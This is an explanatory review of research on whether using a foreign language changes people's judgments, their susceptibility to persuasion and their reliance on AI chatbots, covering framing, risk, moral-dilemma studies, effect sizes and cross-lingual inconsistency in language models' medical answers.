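# Does the language of interaction change how easily people are persuaded or misled by AI?

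## What changes when someone uses an AI in a foreign language?

People who speak several languages often read, judge and decide in a foreign language. Researchers in this field use that term for a language people learned after their native one, usually in class, and understand well without using it as a native speaker does. A native language is the one a person acquired first, usually at home in childhood. Since 2012, psychologists have reported that people can make different judgments or choices on the same task depending on which of the two languages they use, which they call the foreign language effect. With an AI chatbot, the task itself may also change, because the chatbot normally replies in the language of the question and what it says can differ between languages.

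Suppose a woman in Izmir who grew up speaking Turkish and learned English at school takes denosumab, an injected drug for osteoporosis. She asks a chatbot, first in Turkish and then in English, whether stopping the drug would raise her risk of breaking a vertebra. If one conversation worries her more than the other, the cause could be a difference between the two languages in how she thinks and feels, in what the wording conveys, or in how accurate and careful the AI system is. Most of the evidence addresses only one of these causes at a time.

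### The reader, the wording and the AI

The closest experiment on how a foreign language affects the reader did not involve AI. *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care* (Hayakawa, Pan and Marian, 2021) randomly assigned 160 native Mandarin speakers, who were studying at or had graduated from American universities, to read ten medical scenarios in either Mandarin or English. Each scenario described an illness, a preventive treatment and the possible harm from accepting or declining it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who read in Mandarin rated the badness of the symptoms and side effects at 71.8 on average, compared with 60.5 for those who read in English.

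The English readers did not think the harms less likely, though, and they were about as willing to accept treatment (65.0 against 65.4). But they gave more weight to numbers. Their estimates of their own risk followed the stated population risk more closely, and their willingness to be treated followed the balance of expected harms more closely. If this carries over to the woman in Izmir, she would find the same paragraph about spinal fractures less troubling in English, even if the chatbot's two versions matched perfectly.

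Versions of an answer in different languages are unlikely to match perfectly, because languages differ in how their speakers express certainty. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer the same multiple-choice questions in different languages and include a phrase in each answer showing how sure it was, such as "I think" or "definitely". In Japanese, 59% of these phrases expressed weak confidence. In Mandarin, 80% expressed strong confidence, compared with 42% in English. Linguists have documented similar habits in human speakers, so a Japanese "I think" may be partly a form of politeness. Readers seem to allow for this, since bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation. A faithful translation can therefore keep the content but change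 how sure the speaker sounds.

Language can also act as a source cue, a sign of who is speaking and whether to trust them. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review chapter, describes a study in Hong Kong in which native speakers of Chinese became more inclined to get a COVID-19 vaccine when they read about it in English. Greater trust in the English text explained the difference. The readers may have associated English with international medicine, though that is a guess.

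The AI system's answers can also change with the language. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put more than 400 health questions, including the one about denosumab, to four models in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. The core of the answer usually matched the English one, with mismatches in 15 to 38% of cases, depending on model and language. Passages on caveats and individual circumstances differed in 60 to 86% of cases, counting a missing passage as a mismatch. Turkish answers often left out the caveats, the references to guidelines and the advice to see a professional. The woman could therefore get the same "yes" in both languages but learn only from the English reply that she should talk to her doctor before stopping.

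Those models date from 2024, and the strongest systems now vary less. *HealMed* (2026) is a medical test in nine languages, not including Turkish. Five commercial models scored only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the better-resourced languages. The average across all 14 models, however, fell 29 points from English to Zulu. How cautiously a model responds can also vary by language. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which scores the safety of models' responses from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 did as well across four languages as in English, while Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across the four.

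An AI can answer the same question differently in two languages without either answer being wrong. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) give the example of osteoporosis in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. American guidelines assess fracture risk using bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with some fifty variables beyond bone density, gender and age. An answer in German that followed the latter would correctly differ from one based on the American guidelines. But language is a poor guide to where someone lives. A question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Oaxaca, and a model can't determine which from the language alone.

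### Persuasion, manipulation and reliance

Persuasion here means any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot that gives the woman fracture rates to convince her to stay on her drug is persuading her, and may be helping her. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for instance by frightening her with a vivid description of a collapsing spine. Using a foreign language might well change the effect of manipulation more than that of sound argument. If harms feel less bad in a foreign language, an appeal to fear could become less persuasive while a sound argument remained as persuasive as before. The results of Hayakawa and colleagues fit that idea, but their experiment involved no attempt to persuade anyone, so it remains an inference.

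Reliance is accepting an AI's answer instead of checking it, and overreliance is accepting it when it is wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows the usual practice in this research of treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The woman in Izmir, for example, may say that she does not trust chatbots and still not look anything up. The paper adds that how much reliance is appropriate depends on the accuracy of the advice and on the task. People do not always report their own reliance accurately, so *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a study of chatbots that use minority dialects, gives more weight to whether participants accepted the AI's suggestion than to how much they said they depended on it.

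Rathi and colleagues measured how willing people were to rely on an AI's reply. They gave participants hard geography questions and only the opening words of the reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. Participants then said whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Estimating overreliance requires combining these choices with separate figures on how often the models are wrong.

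### Who takes part in these studies

Most experiments on the foreign language effect use people who learned the foreign language through formal teaching and are good at it. Researchers measure proficiency, or how well a person understands and uses a language, either with a test or by asking people to rate themselves. The Mandarin speakers in the medical experiment rated their speaking, understanding and reading from 0 to 10, and averaged 9.65 in Mandarin and 7.99 in English, where 8 means "very good". All participants scored at least 6 in the language they were assigned.

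Results from competent speakers may not carry over to beginners. A beginner who misses the word "unless" in a drug warning has misunderstood it, which is a different problem from understanding the warning but feeling it less. Even among competent speakers, it is unclear whether the effect weakens as proficiency rises. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* cites studies of moral dilemmas with conflicting results, and a meta-analysis that found no influence of proficiency.

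The effect of language is even harder to predict for people raised with two languages. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect on how 52 students in Mallorca responded to moral dilemmas. The students had grown up with Catalan and learned Spanish as small children. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* (Wong and Ng, 2018) did find an effect among 86 people who had learned English and Chinese early, and it depended on which language was dominant. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues, 2024) found that regional languages, which people typically learn early and speak with family, can shift moral choices much as foreign languages do. Early learning therefore does not reliably remove the effect, and it is hard to predict from this research how the choice of language would affect someone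 who grew up with both Turkish and Kurdish.

### Random assignment and comparison of countries

People choose which language to use with a chatbot, so those who write in English may differ in other ways from those who write in their native language. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of language by comparing their real conversations. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) surveyed 42 multilingual students, most of them from Curaçao or Aruba. They mostly preferred Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba), the islands' creole, with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with AI. Someone who switches to English for a chatbot may be better educated, more used to the technology or asking about different things, and any of these could affect how easily the chatbot misleads them.

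Researchers can separate the effect of language from differences between the people who use it by randomly assigning bilinguals who share a native language to do a task in either that language or a foreign one. In a large enough sample, the two groups will be similar in education, age and experience with AI, so a difference in their results is due to the language.

The effect may still be due to that particular language rather than to its being foreign. English has its own grammar and associations, and the medical experiment tested only native Mandarin speakers using English. Researchers can separate the two explanations by adding a group with the languages swapped. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes a study of moral dilemmas in which half the participants were native Spanish speakers using English and half were native English speakers using Spanish. Both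 groups judged differently in their foreign language, so neither Spanish nor English itself could be responsible. Few studies of AI have this design, partly because proficient learners are much easier to find in one direction than in the other. For example, far more Turkish speakers have good English than English speakers have good Turkish.

When researchers randomly assign people to talk to a live chatbot in Turkish or English, the user's state of mind, the wording and the quality of the answers all change at once. The experiment gives a sound estimate of the total effect, which may be all a hospital needs, but it doesn't show which of these changes caused it. To isolate the effect of language on the reader, researchers have to fix the text in advance and translate it carefully. To isolate its effect on the AI, they can leave users out. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) did this in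 *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*. They gave five models the same 180 patient cases in English and French and had two physicians grade the replies.

The other common design compares countries. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether an AI should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to local culture. American medical professionals leaned slightly towards adapting it, while German and Spanish ones did not. Respondents in the three countries also differed in health system, medical training and how they entered the sample, so language may not explain the difference. One group, the anthropologists in Germany, had 17 people.

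Running an experiment inside each country helps only in part. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested a more humanlike chatbot on users in several countries. It did not raise trust everywhere, but in an exploratory analysis Brazilian participants reported more trust in AI after using it. Because the experimenters controlled how humanlike the chatbot was, they can attribute the change within Brazil to its design. They could not assign nationality, so the difference between Brazil and other countries could come from Portuguese, from Brazilian culture or politics, or from the kind of Brazilian who joins online studies. Such comparisons can show that a result from one country does not hold in another, but not that language is the reason.

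### How to read an effect size

Studies in this area use different scales, from ratings out of 100 to yes-or-no choices, and a gap of 11 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's answers vary. Researchers therefore often report a standardised effect size. The most common one for two groups is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average.

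In the medical experiment, for example, the averages were 71.81 and 60.51 and the standard deviation was about 12.1, so *d* = (71.81 − 60.51) / 12.1, or roughly 0.93. This is a large effect by the usual benchmarks (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). A small effect would have been a gap of about two and a half points. The same gap is a smaller effect when scores vary more. Willingness to accept treatment had a standard deviation of about 33 in the same experiment, so a difference of 11 points would have been only about a third of a standard deviation.

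The benchmarks for effect sizes are conventions, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who proposed them, called them arbitrary. Small effects can still matter, and *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates with a *d* of just 0.1. Small effects can also add up when they recur often, and about 60% of the students in *Beyond Bilingual* used AI every day.

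## Does a foreign language make decisions less biased?

Much of the research on the foreign language effect concerns biases, which are errors that most people make in the same direction. In the framing effect, one of the best known, people choose differently depending on whether a text describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses. A chatbot can use framing to steer people toward one choice without stating anything false, for example by telling a patient that 10% of people die in an operation rather than that 90% survive. However, the main experiments on framing in a foreign language used text written by researchers, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference.

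The standard test of framing is the disease problem, in which participants choose between two medicines for a new disease that will otherwise kill 600,000 people. Some read that Medicine A will save 200,000 people for certain, while Medicine B has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Others read that 400,000 people will die with Medicine A, while Medicine B has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600,000 do. Both versions describe the same outcomes, and the two medicines save the same number of people on average. Yet most people prefer the sure option when they read about lives saved, and more choose the gamble when they read about lives lost.

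### Framing in two languages

Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012), in *The Foreign-Language Effect*, gave this problem to 121 students in the United States who were native English speakers and had started learning Japanese at an average age of 17. In English, 77% chose the sure option when the options were described in lives saved, and 47% when they were described in lives lost. In Japanese, the reported statistics imply a gap of only about three percentage points.

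Only about 30 people read each version in Japanese, so the true gap could easily have been 20 points. But in two more experiments, 144 Korean students (using Korean or English) and 103 English speakers studying in Paris (using English or French) read a similar problem about 600,000 jobs. Both groups also showed a framing effect only in their native language. Across all three experiments, the difference between native and foreign languages was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001).

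These participants were not especially proficient. The Koreans rated their English at 4.4 out of 10, and the students in Paris rated their French at 3.8. If they had struggled with the text and chosen at random, the framing effect would also have vanished. Keysar and colleagues therefore asked people to translate the text afterwards and excluded those who had misunderstood something important. They also gave the jobs problem in Spanish to 84 English-speaking students in Chicago, who chose the sure option about equally often in both frames (75% and 71%). For a third group, the sure option saved only 1,000 jobs and the gamble had a two-in-three chance of saving them all. Only 14% chose the sure option, so the students were clearly paying attention to the content.

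Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2013), in *"Piensa" twice* (*piensa* is Spanish for "think"), repeated the test with Spanish speakers in Barcelona, who used English, and Arabic speakers in Haifa, who used Hebrew. They also wrote a version in which a company stood to lose 600,000 euros. The framing effect shrank in the foreign language but did not disappear. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the sure option.

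| Problem and languages | Native: gains | Native: losses | Gap | Foreign: gains | Foreign: losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease (Spanish, English) | 68% | 34% | 34 | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Disease (Arabic, Hebrew) | 76% | 43% | 33 | 73% | 63% | 10 |
| Company money (Spanish, English) | 71% | 56% | 15 | 67% | 61% | 6 |

People responded to gains in much the same way in either language, but those who read about losses gambled less often in the foreign one. With the three groups combined, the gap between frames was 26 points in the native language and 11 in the foreign language. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the difference between those gaps is only just large enough to distinguish from chance, even with 656 people. The researchers in Barcelona assigned languages to whole classrooms of about 50 students rather than to individuals, so differences between classes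 may have affected the results.

### Bets, lotteries and bargains

Most people dislike losing $10 more than they like winning $10, which psychologists call loss aversion. It leads them to refuse a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $10, even though they would gain money on average from such bets. Keysar and colleagues offered 146 Korean students 18 hypothetical bets with a 50% chance of winning, all favourable on average. The students accepted 67% in English and 57% in Korean. Language mattered only when the stakes were high, as in a bet to win 170,000 won (about $170) or lose 119,000.

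In a smaller experiment with real money, 54 English-speaking students each received $15, which they could bet one dollar at a time on coin flips. A correct guess turned the dollar into $2.50, and a wrong guess lost it. Students who did the task in Spanish took 71% of the bets, compared with 54% for those who did it in English. The effect was medium-sized (*d* = 0.55), but with so few participants it only narrowly reached statistical significance.

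All these bets were favourable, so the results can't show whether using a foreign language helped people judge the bets better or just made them keener to gamble. A lottery test by Costa and colleagues helps distinguish between these explanations. In the test, 300 students chose ten times between a safer lottery, which paid €2.00 or €1.60, and a riskier one, which paid €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of winning the larger prize started at 10% and rose by 10 percentage points with each choice.

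In the first four choices, the safer lottery is worth more on average, and students picked it about equally often in Spanish and English. At the fifth, the riskier lottery is worth more on average (€1.98 against €1.80), but 63% of students still picked the safer one in Spanish, compared with 51% in English. If English had made them keener on gambling, they should also have taken more risks in the first four choices. They were also more consistent in English, where 12% switched back and forth between the two types of lottery, compared with 24% in Spanish.

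A foreign language can also make people gamble less. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which Chinese speakers gambled more cautiously after good results when the results were shown in English. People are usually tempted to take more risks after winning, even when each round is independent of the last. If good news is less exciting in a foreign language, that temptation may be weaker.

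Results for shopping decisions were mixed. Costa and colleagues asked students whether they would drive 20 minutes to save €5 on a calculator. In Spanish, 38% said they would if the calculator cost €15, but only 10% if it cost €125. In English, the figures were 46% and 31%. The saving is €5 either way, so the English answers were more consistent, but driving 20 minutes for a 4% discount is not clearly better judgment. In another problem, a woman arrives at a theatre having lost either her tickets or their value in cash. People are more likely to think she will pay for new tickets if she lost cash, and this bias was just as large in English as in Spanish. Costa and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt less involved because the story was about someone else.

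### Judgments of risky technologies

For some judgments, it is unclear what an unbiased answer would be. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes a study by Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2015) in which native Italian speakers judged hazards such as nuclear power and nanotechnology in either Italian or English. Participants felt less negative about the hazards in English and judged them less risky and more beneficial.

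A technology can have both high risks and high benefits, so participants were probably judging both partly by how the technology made them feel. Whether English improved their judgment depends on how dangerous the technology is. Someone with an exaggerated fear of nuclear power may judge its risks more accurately in English, while someone reading about a serious hazard in English may not worry enough.

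### How large is the effect on average?

*The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 47 experiments from 17 studies. People using a foreign language were less risk-averse across the nine experiments on risk, and more willing to accept harm for a better overall outcome across the 38 on moral decisions.

A larger meta-analysis in 2022 covered 91 experiments, about four-fifths of them on moral dilemmas, with 13,886 participants in total. The odds of making the unbiased choice (or, in a moral dilemma, the one that saves more lives) were 1.34 times as high in a foreign language as in a native one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 1.60. If half of people made that choice in their native language, about 57% would do so in a foreign one. This odds ratio corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.16, a little below the usual benchmark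 for a small effect. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference in the effect between risk problems and moral dilemmas. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar effect of 0.23 for moral judgments alone, using a measure closely related to *d*.

Individual experiments varied widely around these averages. The 2022 meta-analysis estimated that 95% of similar future studies would find odds ratios between 0.29 and 6.11, where a ratio below 1 means more bias in the foreign language. By a rough calculation from that range, about a third of such studies would find no effect or a reversed one. Small studies with null or reversed results were also missing from the data, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, but a formal test found no evidence of such publication bias.

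Another weakness of the meta-analysis is how it scored the disease problem. It used only the version about lives lost and counted the sure option as the unbiased choice. But the framing effect is the difference in people's choices between the two versions, so someone who simply prefers certainty when reading a foreign language would look less biased by this measure. This may have happened in Paris, where Keysar and colleagues found that students using French often chose the sure option in both versions.

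Neither meta-analysis found that proficiency changed the effect. Circi and colleagues tested this only for moral decisions, where the effect did depend on how similar the two languages were. Both meta-analyses could easily have missed an influence of proficiency because they had to rely on each group's average, which usually came from people's own ratings. Most participants in the larger one were also at an intermediate level.

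Experiments by Dylman and Champoux-Larsson (2020) with Swedish speakers hint that a foreign language affects decisions less when people know it well. When the disease problem was described in terms of lives lost, 72% of participants chose the gamble in both Swedish and English. In a separate comparison, 71% chose it in Swedish but only 52% in French. Participants rated their English at 7.5 out of 10 and their French at 5.2. Proficiency may not be the reason for the difference, though, because Swedes also hear much more English than French in daily life. The French comparison also had only about 50 people per language.

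### Biases that stay the same or get worse

Some biases seem to be just as strong in a foreign language. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* (Vives, Aparici and Costa, 2018) examined outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew at the time. 684 Spanish speakers read about a doctor who operates on a man with heart disease, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Some participants read that the man recovered and others that he died. On a scale from 1 to 7, those reading in Spanish rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points higher if the man recovered. For those reading in English, the difference was 0.54 points, so the bias was no smaller.

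Vives and colleagues also studied the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked 496 people to rank statements about her by probability. Many people rank "works in a bank and is a feminist activist" above "works in a bank", but the first can't be more probable, because everyone it describes also works in a bank. Participants made this error about as often in English as in Spanish. The researchers also found that language had no effect on people's tendency to ignore how common something is when judging its probability.

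A foreign language does not seem to help with trick questions in logic either. The cognitive reflection test has three such questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Białek (2023), in *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, gives the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people are tempted to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Costa and colleagues found that students did no better on this test in English than in Spanish.

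Even the effect on betting is not very reliable. The chapter *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* lists two papers as finding no effect: Muda and colleagues (2020) on gambling judgments, and Hayakawa and colleagues (2018) on the effect's reliability. The 2022 meta-analysis includes figures from the Hayakawa paper. In two groups of Polish speakers, a smaller share turned down a bet in English than in their native language (31% against 37%, and 78% against 90%). But the share was higher in English among Chinese speakers (78% against 73%) and almost the same in both languages among Spanish speakers.

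Using a foreign language can also strengthen an irrational belief. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2025), in *What goes around comes around*, studied immanent justice, the belief that earlier bad behaviour caused a misfortune even when the two could not be connected, such as that a man was struck by lightning because he had cheated on his taxes. In five experiments, 1,875 bilinguals endorsed such explanations more when they read about the events in a foreign language. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

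Poor comprehension does not seem to explain the effect, which was largely unrelated to proficiency. According to University of Exeter's *Foreign language use increases ‘karma effect’*, it did not occur in stories where the misfortune followed a neutral action. It also disappeared when the researchers prompted people to think rationally. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice in a foreign language therefore can't count on being more rational in general. They might be just as quick to blame a doctor for bad luck, or quicker to think a patient deserved it.

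### Does the effect depend on emotion and wording?

*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* offers a possible explanation for these mixed results. According to the chapter, the effect tends to be stronger when a problem arouses emotion and depends heavily on language, as the disease problem does. It is often absent from neutral problems that mainly require logic or arithmetic, such as a choice between a sum of money and a gamble shown as a pie chart. *Does language shape the way we think?* (Purpuri, Vasta and colleagues, 2025), a review of 28 articles, also found that some effects were clearest in emotional contexts.

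The results for Linda and for the bat and ball fit this account well. The lotteries fit it less well, because they consisted almost entirely of numbers and English still made a difference. The same is true of the bets that Korean students accepted or refused, which were little more than two amounts of money. The surgery story does not fit well either, because it involves a patient's death and consists mostly of words, but language did not change the outcome bias.

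Vives and colleagues explain that last result by arguing that a foreign language reduces a bias only when emotion causes the bias, not whenever the story is emotional. Loss aversion would qualify if it comes from a fear of losing, but people may judge a doctor by the result for other reasons. This accounts for the surgery story, but it is hard to use for predictions because researchers often disagree about what causes a bias. It also doesn't explain why a foreign language made people more likely to see misfortune as deserved. When a problem is emotional and wordy, language may affect people's decisions, but we can't tell from this whether they will decide better.

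The evidence for the pattern is also indirect, because it comes from comparing experiments that differed in their languages, participants and tasks as well as in emotion and wording. A better test would randomly assign bilinguals to emotional or neutral versions of the same choice, each either written out in full or reduced to numbers. The closest comparison so far is between the two problems that Costa and colleagues gave to Spanish speakers. Using English instead of Spanish cut the framing effect from 34 points to 17 when lives were at stake and from 15 to 6 when a company's money was at stake. The proportional reduction was no smaller for money, but the framing effect for money was too weak, even in Spanish, for the comparison to be strong evidence.

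## Does a foreign language change moral judgment?

Many experiments on the foreign language effect use moral dilemmas, which typically ask people whether they would harm one person to save several others. These experiments did not involve AI. But people who review AI output also have to judge how harmful or wrong something is, so it matters whether language changes these judgments.

The best-known example is the footbridge dilemma. You are on a footbridge as a small train heads for five people. It will kill them unless you push a heavy man onto the track, which will stop the train but kill him. In the switch dilemma, you can save the five by diverting the train onto another track, where it will kill one person. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, yet most people would divert the train and few would push the man.

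Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave both dilemmas to 397 native Spanish speakers who had learned English and 328 native English speakers who had learned Spanish, all of them students. Only 18% of those using their native language said they would push the man, compared with 44% of those using a foreign language. On the switch dilemma, language made no difference (81% and 80%).

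In the study mentioned earlier that swapped the two languages, both groups were more willing to push when the text was in their foreign language. Among native English speakers, 18% would push when the text was in English and 40% when it was in Spanish. Among native Spanish speakers, 19% would push when the text was in Spanish and 47% when it was in English.

Poor comprehension doesn't seem to explain the gap. People who choose at random will push the man about half the time, but their choices would also have brought the share who pulled the switch down toward half. That share stayed at 80%. However, the researchers assigned languages to whole classes, as in the Barcelona framing experiments, and this may have added to the gap.

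In a separate experiment, Costa and colleagues assigned languages to 317 people individually. The gap was half as large, with 20% saying they would push the man in their native language and 33% in the foreign language. The share rose in all four groups, but by very different amounts. None of the Koreans would push him in Korean, and 7.5% would in English. Among people learning Hebrew in Israel, the share rose from 10% to 75%, but that group had only 18 people.

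### Does accepting harm mean caring more about outcomes?

Researchers usually call the choice to push "utilitarian", because it produces the best outcome overall, and the refusal "deontological", because it follows a rule such as "do not kill". People who are more willing to push when using a foreign language may care more about saving lives, as these labels suggest. But as *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* explains, they could also be more willing only because the rule against killing matters less to them. A single yes-or-no question can't distinguish between these explanations.

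Conway and Gawronski (2013) adapted a method called process dissociation to separate them. Participants respond to ten pairs of dilemmas. Both dilemmas in a pair describe the same harmful act, but its benefit is large in one and small in the other. In an example from Peressotti and colleagues, a police officer could torture a suspect to find out where he has hidden his remaining bombs. In one version, the bombs injure people outside cafes. In the other, they go off when nobody is around and spray nearby objects with paint.

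When the bombs would injure people, concern for outcomes is a reason to accept torture, and the rule against harm is a reason to reject it. When the bombs would only spray paint, both are reasons to reject it. The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability *U*. A person who does not decide by outcomes follows the rule against harm with probability *D*, and otherwise accepts the harm.

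In the paint version, the person rejects torture if either concern decides the answer, which has a probability of *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*. In the injury version, the person rejects torture only if outcomes do not decide the answer and the rule does, which has a probability of (1 − *U*) × *D*. The difference between these probabilities is *U*. Researchers can therefore estimate both concerns from how often someone rejects each kind of harm:

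*U* = share rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when the benefit is large

*D* = share rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − *U*)

Suppose a woman answering in her native language rejects eight of the ten harms that bring a small benefit and six of the ten that bring a large benefit. Her *U* is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and her *D* is 0.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75. The table shows three ways a foreign language might change her answers. All the numbers are invented.

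| | Harms rejected, small benefit | Harms rejected, large benefit | *U* (outcomes) | *D* (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Foreign: rules matter less | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| Foreign: outcomes matter more | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Foreign: both matter less | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.6 |

If rules come to matter less to her, she accepts seven of the ten harms with a large benefit instead of four. She also accepts seven if outcomes come to matter more, so an ordinary dilemma study could not distinguish the two changes. Only the harms with a small benefit distinguish them, because she accepts those more often if rules matter less and less often if outcomes matter more. If rules and outcomes both come to matter less to her, the effects can cancel out, and an ordinary study would find no change.

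Process dissociation can't distinguish people who care about moral rules from people who simply prefer not to act, because rejecting harm in its dilemmas always means doing nothing. A newer method, the CNI model (consequences, norms and inaction), adds dilemmas in which a moral rule requires people to act. This allows researchers to estimate a general preference for doing nothing separately from concern for consequences and moral rules.

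### Which concern becomes weaker?

*Thinking More or Feeling Less?* (Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments that used process dissociation to measure concern for rules and concern for outcomes separately. Participants showed less concern for rules when using a foreign language in all six experiments, and less concern for outcomes in three. *Reading dilemmas in a foreign language reduces both deontological and utilitarian response* (Muda, Niszczota and colleagues, 2018) found that both concerns were weaker in a foreign language.

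Białek and colleagues (2019) used the CNI model with native Polish speakers, who read 24 dilemmas in either Polish or a foreign language (English, German, Spanish or French). *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants accepted harm about equally often in Polish and in the foreign language. But the model showed that they were less sensitive to both norms and consequences in the foreign language. This resembles the last row of the table, where two changes offset each other.

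Two later studies found that only concern for rules declined. Peressotti and colleagues tested 608 Italians. One group's average *D* score was 0.74 in Italian and 0.69 in English, and the other's was 0.77 in Italian and 0.70 in the regional language Venetian. *U* scores were about 0.03 lower in both English and Venetian than in Italian, which could easily be due to chance.

*Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* tested 237 native Russian speakers. When a sacrifice had a large benefit, they accepted it 42% of the time in Russian and 50% of the time in English. Concern for rules was lower in English (*d* = 0.35), while concern for outcomes was almost the same (*d* = 0.04). However, participants who did worse on an English test also showed less concern for outcomes in English than in Russian.

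None of these five studies found that people cared more about outcomes in a foreign language, so "utilitarian" is a misleading name for the shift. If people accept more harm because a rule matters less to them, they should also be more willing to accept harm that does little good, such as torturing someone to protect a few cafes from paint.

### How reliable is the effect?

*The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) casts some doubt on all of this. The preregistered study tested native English speakers in the United States who also knew Spanish. In the first experiment, 150 people responded to 24 dilemmas, and the odds of accepting harm were almost the same in Spanish as in English (odds ratio 0.98). In the second, 121 people completed a process dissociation test, and neither score differed reliably between the languages.

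Language did affect how participants reached their decisions. They took longer in Spanish in both experiments. In the first, they were also less confident and more likely to change their answer when they saw the same dilemma again. Hu and colleagues suspect that publication bias makes the effect on moral choices look more reliable than it is.

Their own results contradict the earlier ones less clearly than they might seem to, though. In the second experiment, *D* was 0.05 lower in Spanish, the same difference that Peressotti and colleagues found between Italian and English. With only 121 participants, a difference of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. The first experiment is stronger evidence against an effect. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.70 to 1.38, which excludes the 1.64 that Hu and colleagues had taken from an earlier meta-analysis to plan their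 sample size, but still allows for a smaller effect.

In *The moral foreign language effect is stable across presentation modalities*, Muda, Pieńkosz and colleagues also found no consistent effect of a foreign language on moral judgments, whether people read the dilemmas or listened to them. They reanalysed an experiment that had originally shown an effect only when people listened, and ran another themselves.

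Combining many studies gives a clearer picture. The meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues covered 46 samples with 9,672 participants in total. The overall effect of 0.23 hides a difference between types of judgment:

| Type of judgment | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| Impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
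| Everyday moral judgments | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

The effect for personal dilemmas is small to medium, well below what Costa and colleagues found with their 725 students. By a rough calculation, an effect of 0.32 would raise the share of people willing to push the man from 18% to about 30%, compared with 44% in their study. The effect may be somewhat stronger for the footbridge dilemma than for other personal dilemmas. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015) combined three experiments on the footbridge dilemma and found an average effect of 0.52.

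The effect for impersonal dilemmas depends on how people answer. It was 0.27 when they gave a rating on a scale, but only 0.05 when they answered yes or no, possibly because a rating can show a change of opinion too small to turn a no into a yes.

### Does proficiency matter?

The two general meta-analyses found that proficiency made no difference, but research on personal dilemmas suggests that it does. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) combined experiments with yes-or-no answers and found that, in personal dilemmas, participants who rated their foreign-language reading more highly were less likely to accept the sacrifice. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues point out that the general meta-analyses used overall proficiency ratings, which may be less informative than reading ratings when the task is to read a story.

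Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues also reviewed 57 experiments from 11 articles. They converted self-rated proficiency to a 0–100 scale and counted averages of 70 or more as high. On personal dilemmas, about 85% of experiments with intermediate speakers found an effect, compared with about half of those with highly proficient speakers. On impersonal dilemmas, most experiments found no effect at either proficiency level.

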